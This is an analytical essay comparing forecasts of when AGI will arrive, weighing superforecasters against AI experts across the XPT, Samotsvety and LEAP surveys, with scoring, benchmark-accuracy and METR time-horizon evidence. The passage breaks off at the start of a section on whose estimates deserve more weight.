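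The eight Samotsvety forecasters gave median dates ranging from 2034 to 2060, and the median of those dates was 2038. Even the latest only matched the XPT superforecasters' median for advanced AI. But the two groups gave about the same probability to dates after 2100, 19% for Samotsvety and roughly 20% for the superforecasters, so they disagreed almost entirely about timing within this century.

The definitions explain part of the gap. Samotsvety's AGI had to pass for a top-5% human with access to experts, which sounds harder than the XPT's Turing test, but Samotsvety's pass mark was lenient. At least half the judges had to rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the human contestants, so it could pass even if most contestants seemed more human. The machine also didn't have to meet the XPT's other three criteria. Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the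 definition and ignore awkward edge cases.

Samotsvety's September 2022 forecasts allow a better comparison, because they defined AGI in terms of replacing human labour, as FRI's post-tournament survey did. Samotsvety gave 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Drawing a straight line between those points gives about 52% by 2070, compared with 13% from the XPT's superforecasters and 20% from its AI experts. The gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, both strong forecasters, was more than five times the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

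A good forecasting record therefore doesn't by itself lead people to expect AGI late. If FRI had recruited superforecasters like Samotsvety's, the 2022 gap in dates could have disappeared or reversed.

We still need to know why Samotsvety was different. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the XPT's superforecasters as lacking expertise in AI, but notes that Samotsvety's forecasters were selected for their interest in it. Samotsvety warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to join the exercise. People might learn from studying AI that transformative AI is coming soon, or those who already expect it soon might be more likely to study AI.

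Samotsvety's account gives some support to the idea that forecasters raise their forecasts as they learn more about AI. It raised its own between September and January, and attributed the change to more time thinking about the question, hands-on use of the latest systems and news of investment. But it had also switched to a definition that AI might satisfy sooner. Its track record has the same weakness as the superforecasters', because it comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

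### Did the scoring create the gap?

Some readers suspected that the prizes encouraged low estimates of extinction, since nobody can collect a prize after the world ends. Astral Codex Ten replies that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of smaller disasters. In any case, this incentive wouldn't be a reason to predict AGI in 2060 instead of 2046.

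Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say, is a more plausible source of distortion. Although XPT participants gave those predictions separately, some may have moved their own answers towards what they expected others to say. If both groups expected the same overall average, this would have made the gap between them look smaller. For example, if everyone gave that average and their own view equal weight, a real disagreement of 28 years would appear as 14. Reciprocal scoring could have widened the gap only if the groups disagreed more about what others would say than about AI.

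FRI asked one question both with and without incentives, which allows a direct check on the effect of scoring. The superforecasters' median probability of a year with more than 15% economic growth by 2100 was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the unrewarded survey afterwards. More people answered the survey, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that scoring pushed their forecasts far from their real views.

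Scoring also matters if we use it to decide whom to believe. Hadshar reports that participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk, in both groups. The AI experts who scored in the top fifth of their group were much closer to the superforecasters than to their own colleagues:

| Median forecast | All AI experts | Top-scoring fifth of AI experts | All superforecasters |
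|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

Counting only the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts would remove about 90% of the percentage-point gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe risk, but that fifth is only about six people.

Superforecasters also scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known their friends' opinions without knowing any more about AI. People who assume others think like them will also predict a group well if they agree with it.

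That doesn't fully explain the pattern among the experts. An expert who shared the superforecasters' views would find it easier to predict superforecasters but harder to predict fellow experts. The high-scoring experts may have been more careful, or may have understood the other side better. Neither would prove them right about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-run questions and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

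## Whose AI forecasts have been more accurate so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from nuclear weapons and carbon capture to AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did.

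### Four surprises in AI

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests:

- MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options each, so that guessing scores 25%
- QuALITY, multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, many of which a reader can't answer by skimming
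- the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who have two days to write proofs for six problems

The XPT asked what scores AI would reach on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and in what year AI would win Olympiad gold. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results:

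| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

"Domain experts" seems to mean AI specialists here, because FRI uses the same term for the people who gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. The AI experts' median was 9%, while experts of all kinds gave 3%.

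The AI experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on every test, but still not good. If someone's probabilities are reliable, events they rate at 25% should happen about one time in four, and all four of these events happened. But these four are only part of the record on AI. FRI also scored forecasts of other indicators of AI progress, and a summary of surprises will tend to lead with the biggest ones.

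The groups gave similar forecasts for the three benchmarks in 2030, so they probably disagreed more about how soon the scores would rise than about how high they would go.

### How far should four results change our minds?

Suppose that either the AI experts or the superforecasters had the right picture of how fast AI improves on tests. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that it was the AI experts:

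odds after the results = odds before × (probability the AI experts gave the results / probability the superforecasters gave them)

If the four results are independent, we can multiply the four ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who began with even odds should now be 98% sure that the AI experts had the better picture.

But the four results are correlated, because the same few companies built the models that did well on all four tests, and a model that gets better at reasoning tends to improve on each of them. A superforecaster who gave a 10% chance to language models improving very quickly, and expected all four results if they did, would have given the whole set a probability of about 10%. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which makes their forecasts look far worse than they were.

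At the other extreme, we could count all four as one surprise and use the typical ratio, the geometric mean:

65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

Even odds then become only 74%. This is a rough way to handle the overlap. For instance, if winning Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the probability of all four would be the probability of the gold medal, and the ratio would be 3.7.

A middle course is to treat the three benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as another. The benchmark scores rose partly because companies trained larger models, while the Olympiad result owed more to the "reasoning models" that arrived about two years after the tournament. This gives a ratio of about 10 (2.6 × 3.7). The table shows how confident a reader should end up, depending on where they started:

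| Starting confidence in the AI experts' picture | Four surprises (65 to 1) | Two surprises (10 to 1) | One surprise (2.8 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 91% | 74% |
| 20% | 94% | 71% | 41% |

A reader who strongly favoured the superforecasters in 2022 could therefore still favour them slightly, but only by counting all of AI's results on these tests as one surprise, when it seems more accurate to count them as two.

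Comparing only these two groups also leaves out anyone who expected faster progress than both. A hypothetical forecaster who gave each of the four results an 80% chance would beat the AI experts by about 205 to 1 if the results were independent, and by 3.8 to 1 if they counted as a single surprise. These tests provide stronger evidence that both groups were too cautious than that one group was better than the other.

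### Climate technology went the other way

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and here the experts were further off. One question was about the cost of green hydrogen, which is made using renewable electricity. Another was about how much carbon dioxide direct air capture plants would remove from the atmosphere.

| 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
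|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In all six comparisons, on AI and on climate, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. A general habit of expecting slow change would produce this pattern. It would improve accuracy in fields that change slowly and reduce it in a field that changes fast, so the two groups could be about equally accurate overall.

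The habit can't have been very strong, because the superforecasters still forecast 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. Another explanation fits the six results just as well: specialists may be too optimistic about their own fields, and AI happened to progress faster than even its optimists expected. Some XPT teams argued at the time that AI experts shouldn't be deferred to because specialists are too optimistic.

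We can partly separate the two explanations using the other experts' views on AI. If specialists were optimistic only about their own fields, specialists in nuclear or biological risk should have agreed with the superforecasters about AI. But the median date for advanced AI was 2046 among experts of all kinds, the same as among AI experts and 14 years earlier than among superforecasters. This favours the explanation that experts and superforecasters differed in how much change they expected in general. The evidence is weak, though, because the specialists were on teams with AI experts, and at least one admitted following the others on AI.

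Superforecasters' better results on hydrogen are a poor reason to trust their dates for AI. Developers of direct air capture have to build plants and find someone to pay for the carbon they remove, while a company can release a better language model to millions of people in a day. The climate results would be more relevant if AI's effects depended mostly on factories, power stations and regulators.

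### A tie, and two simple rules that did as well

The overall scores of the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

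Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On such questions, departing from these rules is more likely to reduce accuracy than improve it.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but none that it beat extrapolating trends.

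So neither group forecast much better than a simple extrapolation of past trends, at least over two or three years. That should reduce our confidence in both groups' dates for AGI (2046 and 2060). Replacing the forecasters with a trend line has problems too. The trend rule did well across 38 questions, but these were mostly about things that change slowly, and predicting AGI also requires knowing what level of the trend would count as AGI.

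### Do accurate forecasters have different views about the long run?

FRI compared each participant's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The participants who did best on the short-run questions disagreed about the long-run risks, so their accuracy doesn't give us a good reason to favor one view of those risks. This weakens the case for trusting the low risk estimates that tended to come from the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers.

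A weak correlation could easily have escaped detection, however. A few dozen questions measure a person's skill poorly, and luck in the accuracy scores hides some of any real relationship:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in scores due to skill)

Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With the 111 people who finished the tournament, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so FRI would probably have missed it.

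The accuracy scores also combine different subjects, and being right about hydrogen prices may have little to do with being right about AI. FRI compared accuracy with risk estimates, so we can't tell from its analysis whether the more accurate participants expected AGI earlier or later. FRI plans to repeat the exercise in 2030, when many more questions resolve and it can test how well participants forecast five to eight years ahead.

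### What LEAP's panelists expected from METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons offer a newer test. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs AI models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. These lengths are how long the tasks take people, and AI models usually finish much faster.

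The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a lot. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(50% horizon / task length)

Here β is how much the log-odds of success rise each time the task length halves. An 80% chance of success is a log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6 (an invented but plausible value), a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. Comparing a forecast of the 80% horizon with a published 50% horizon could therefore make an accurate forecast look five times too low.

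Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about the 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Forecast of the 80% horizon | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the whole year and within 24 minutes of the other two forecasts.

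The panelists seem to have expected too slow a trend. To go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 or 3.5 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, and METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours would have given a forecast of about 11 hours by the end of the year.

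In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure can't settle a forecast about 80% success, but the growth rate gives some idea of the likely result. Doubling every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours on 8 May would give about 14 hours by the end of December. Even doubling every seven months would give almost 7 hours.

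These are projections, and METR's new, harder tasks could give a lower figure. But the forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours could be right only if progress nearly stopped in May. Both groups were almost certainly too cautious again, by about the same amount.

The superforecasters look more accurate on the 8-hour question. The 80% horizon would have reached 8 hours in October 2026 at the faster rate, and would reach it in early 2027 at the slower rate. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is closer to both dates than the experts' 2030. This reverses the pattern of 2022, although it is only one question.

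Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon more accurately. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and raised the result a little in case progress had sped up. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is nevertheless close to the original median.

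### How solid are the time horizons?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. Such an error wouldn't affect who wins a bet on METR's published figure, but it would mean the figure overstates or understates what AI can do.

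The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because some of the early growth in time horizons was easy, there was a fair reason to expect a slowdown. But models are now well past 30 minutes, and METR's latest doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown.

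A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. Its human testers also lack the background knowledge an employee would have, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less time. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of a professional's work.

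METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

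In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is enormous, using data OpenAI and Google have released about AI doing research tasks inside the two companies. Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. The real-work horizons, at 80% success, are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

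Naam's 26.7 hours and METR's 27 are close but conflict, because METR's figure is for 50% success and Naam's appears to be for 80%. Naam also derived his figure from Epoch's index of AI capabilities instead of measuring it. On the invented curve above, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours. Extending Mythos Preview's result at METR's growth rate gives only 6.5 hours for 1 September, which would still be 32 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

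Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. Even if such requests account for much of the gap, few people who saw a benchmark horizon of several hours would guess that the same kind of system struggles to do 15-minute tasks reliably at work.

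This also affects how we read the XPT results, because all four of the surprises in 2025 were on tests with clear right answers or proofs that a judge can mark. AI has improved fastest on tasks of this kind. The AI experts' better forecasts are good evidence about progress on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether capable AI will quickly transform the economy, which the superforecasters doubted more. Some XPT questions that resolve in 2030 are more relevant to that, such as how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American GDP comes from software and information services.

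## Do superforecasters still expect later AI than experts?

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. In the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. That three-year difference is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since on the same assumption they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

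In LEAP, AGI means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it counts as having arrived when a majority of the panel agrees that it exists.

### Later than mid-century, or never

The dates of 2047 and 2050 make AGI sound closer than the panelists thought it was, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is:

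P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

That leaves 60% for a later date or never. The same sum gives superforecasters a 60% chance of AGI after 2047 or never, and slightly less for after 2050. For experts, the overall chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058. If superforecasters' answers are spread out in the same way, they reach 50% in about 2055. (These sums multiply one median by another, so they are approximate.)

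The 2022 medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts didn't assume arrival before 2100, so setting them beside 2047 and 2050 is misleading. We can put the XPT's answers on the same footing by interpolating between them:

| Median date, assuming arrival before 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT 2022, advanced AI | about 2054 | about 2045 | 9 |
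| XPT 2022, Bostrom affirms AGI | about 2066 | about 2049 | 17 |
| LEAP 2026, AGI | 2047 | 2050 | −3 |

Starting from one XPT question, superforecasters' dates moved 7 years earlier and experts' dates moved 5 years later; starting from the other, the shifts were 19 years earlier and 1 year later. Superforecasters therefore account for most of the change in the gap, but experts account for a sizeable part of it in the first comparison. LEAP's AGI must also be affordable and on sale, which the XPT's advanced AI didn't have to be. If that makes AGI harder to achieve, the table understates how far superforecasters moved.

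In FRI's survey after the XPT, however, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, against 20% from AI experts. The survey defined AGI mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Both groups' answers in LEAP imply a chance of roughly 60% by 2070. Full substitution may include physical work, which LEAP leaves out, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large rise. On this comparison, the gap between the groups was fairly small to begin with, and both came to expect AGI much sooner.

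### Problems with asking what the panel will say

Critics found that FRI had misreported the answers to another LEAP question that depends on the panel's opinion. In the first wave, in 2025, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and FRI presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

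A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, as the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Take an expert who thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it if it isn't. If *p* is her probability of rapid progress, the share she should predict is:

share = 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

If a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should answer 36%. An answer of 23% would mean she gave it only about a 4% chance. Many panelists probably never did this calculation, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, so we can't tell from the 23% what anyone believes about AI.

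FRI corrected its announcement on 25 November 2025 and changed the report too. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". But FRI defended asking people to predict votes, which anyone can count, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. Karger added that predicting the panel's verdict separates a stubborn person's own view from what they think their peers will conclude. titotal accepts that scoreable questions are useful, but would also ask people directly what they believe.

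For AGI, FRI did ask for a probability, so that mistake doesn't affect the 80%. But the 80% is still the probability that a majority will *agree* that AGI exists. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks the panel will take five years to recognise it, would answer 2050. This wouldn't create or hide a gap between the two groups unless they had different opinions of the panel. FRI has committed to at least three years of surveys, so there may also be no panel to vote in 2047.

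The definition of AGI isn't completely settled either. A footnote in FRI's post describes it as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so someone using that definition would reasonably give a later date.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to the survey's scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have raised their expectations. A LEAP co-author replied that people could choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The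 software part looks much less ambitious now that METR has measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs. The AGI question doesn't use these scenarios, but FRI relied on them in later waves about risks and benefits.

Good Judgment, the company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters, has also complained about FRI's summaries. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejects the word "bullish" for superforecasters' forecasts of when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark, and argues that FRI's blog post is less nuanced than its full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its advice to check the numbers behind a summary is sound.

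### How superforecasters changed their minds

The best evidence that superforecasters changed their views comes from a question FRI asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

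| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The table includes only people who answered both times, so different recruitment can't explain the change. The outcome that superforecasters most often picked as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

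However, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The averages rose because there were many small increases and slightly more large increases than large decreases. FRI has no earlier LEAP forecast of AGI dates, so we have to infer that superforecasters' dates moved for the same reasons as their expectations of AI's impact.

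In 2025 the superforecasters were still somewhat more cautious than the experts. Across LEAP's first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the groups in 69% of forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. For example, they thought autonomous vehicles would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while experts expected 20%. But they expected more from AI in drug discovery, predicting that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. With only 60 superforecasters, the surveys probably missed some real differences, so the 69% doesn't show that the groups agreed on those forecasts.

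By spring 2026 the two groups almost agreed on how important AI would be. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. FRI's examples of level 9 include the Industrial Revolution, so by that standard both groups thought transformative AI by 2040 was a serious possibility.

The experts' 35% is higher than the chance they gave to AGI by 2040, which works out at a little over 20%. Part of the difference is that the 35% is an average, which a few high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. A panelist could also expect AI to transform society before it can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every office job, in which case planners who wait for AGI as LEAP defines it might act too late.

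### A different set of experts

The experts' dates are harder to compare over time, because LEAP's experts are a much larger and broader group than the XPT's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. It weighted the four fields equally, so economists and policy researchers together have half the influence on the results.

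The early results give little sign that economists are more doubtful about AI than other experts, which would push the experts' median date later. FRI compared every pair of fields on every question about AI progress and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance would produce about 20. The extra 12 could reflect small real differences or the overlap between many of the comparisons. Economists could still differ from computer scientists on AGI, because these results are for questions such as how much electricity AI will use, and FRI's post on the eighth wave gives a single AGI date for all experts.

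Ties to effective altruism don't seem to matter much. About 28% of the experts who responded had such ties, compared with 14% of FRI's original target group. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target group. When FRI adjusted the weights to correct for these and other differences, the main results hardly changed.

Weighting can only correct for traits that FRI measured. Its lists held about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them completed a survey. If the economists who replied were more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation, giving economists the right total weight wouldn't fix that. This is less of a worry for superforecasters, since FRI invited 67 and ended up with 60. They also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with the experts' 44, although FRI paid them half as much.

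Experts in general probably did not come to expect AGI later after 2022. AI Impacts asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023, and their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2059 to 2047. LEAP's experts also raised their expectations between 2025 and 2026. The slightly later expert dates in the comparison with the XPT therefore probably come from different people, a harder definition, or chance in the 2022 sample, in which only five or nine AI experts answered.

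LEAP's experts look less alarmed than the XPT's. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts in LEAP's ninth wave put the chance that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The XPT's AI experts had given 12% without assuming rapid progress. Part of the convergence between experts and superforecasters may therefore reflect a change in who counts as an expert, which matters more for forecasts of risk than for forecasts of when AI will arrive.

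### Has the argument moved to what happens after AI arrives?

A small pilot study in 2025 suggests that it has, at least for people who specialise in forecasting AI. METR and FRI asked eight such experts and ten superforecasters whether AI would speed up AI research, and what would happen to society if it did.

They measured speed by "effective compute", which combines extra computation with better algorithms. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a demanding threshold. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year for two years to meet it.

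| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The second row suggests that much of the disagreement about acceleration was about whether AI could do long research projects. When superforecasters assumed that it could, they more than doubled their forecast, while the experts' forecast barely changed. Assuming success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference to either group because many participants already expected it by 2027. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

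Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap on extreme events, which included a COVID-scale disaster and world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which can leave them further apart in percentage points. For example, tripling estimates of 0.5% and 18% gives 1.5% and 54%, which widens the gap from 17.5 to 52.5 points.

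The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because they expected physical and technical obstacles to slow it down and people to intervene. The skeptics in FRI's 2023 study had given much the same reasons for expecting AI to take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

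The disagreement about consequences already existed in 2022, when differences in timelines explained only a small part of the gap in extinction forecasts. It is easier to see now that the disagreement about dates has faded. The pilot can't show how common the disagreement about consequences is, because it had only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Its eight experts were also unusual. Only five had a relevant degree or experience of machine-learning research, and all had some experience of forecasting AI trends.

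LEAP's broader panel of experts expects much less upheaval. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave, they forecast 5% economic growth in rich countries in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be more than double the recent rate but far below the 15% that some studies use to define transformative AI. On growth, these experts seem closer to the superforecasters of 2022 than to the concerned group of 2023.

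On some questions, superforecasters expected more harm or more benefit from AI than experts did. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But they expected the speed of AI progress to make less difference to deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. Experts forecast 1.65 million annual deaths from these diseases in 2050 if progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Many panelists thought poverty and weak health systems, more than a lack of new drugs, would keep people dying. This is similar to the argument about physical obstacles in the pilot.

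The XPT's groups differed sixfold in their estimates of the risk of a global AI catastrophe. FRI's post on the ninth wave doesn't give superforecasters' estimates of that risk, so we can't tell from it whether this gap has closed along with the gap in dates.

### Forecasts from before the summer of 2026

The 2047 and 2050 forecasts are more than six months old. FRI ran the ninth wave from 19 May to 10 June and the tenth from 16 June to 7 July, but both focused on risks and benefits, and FRI's posts on them give no new AGI dates.

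Since then, METR's time horizons have grown faster than either group forecast in May. That should move AGI forecasts earlier, though by less than forecasts about software, because LEAP's definition of AGI requires it to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did. If they have reacted to the news since May in the same way, they may now expect AGI more than three years earlier than experts do.

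## Whose late-arrival estimates deserve more weight in planning?

By spring 2026, superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same chance of AGI arriving late, so a planner could use either group's number. The choice mattered much more in 2022, when superforecasters gave a 79.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI only after 2050 or never, and AI experts gave 54%. How much weight each group deserves still matters because their estimates could diverge again.

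### The case for superforecasters

The case for favouring superforecasters is that they have shown their probabilities are reliable, they have less personal stake in the answer than AI experts do, and they distrust long chains of argument.

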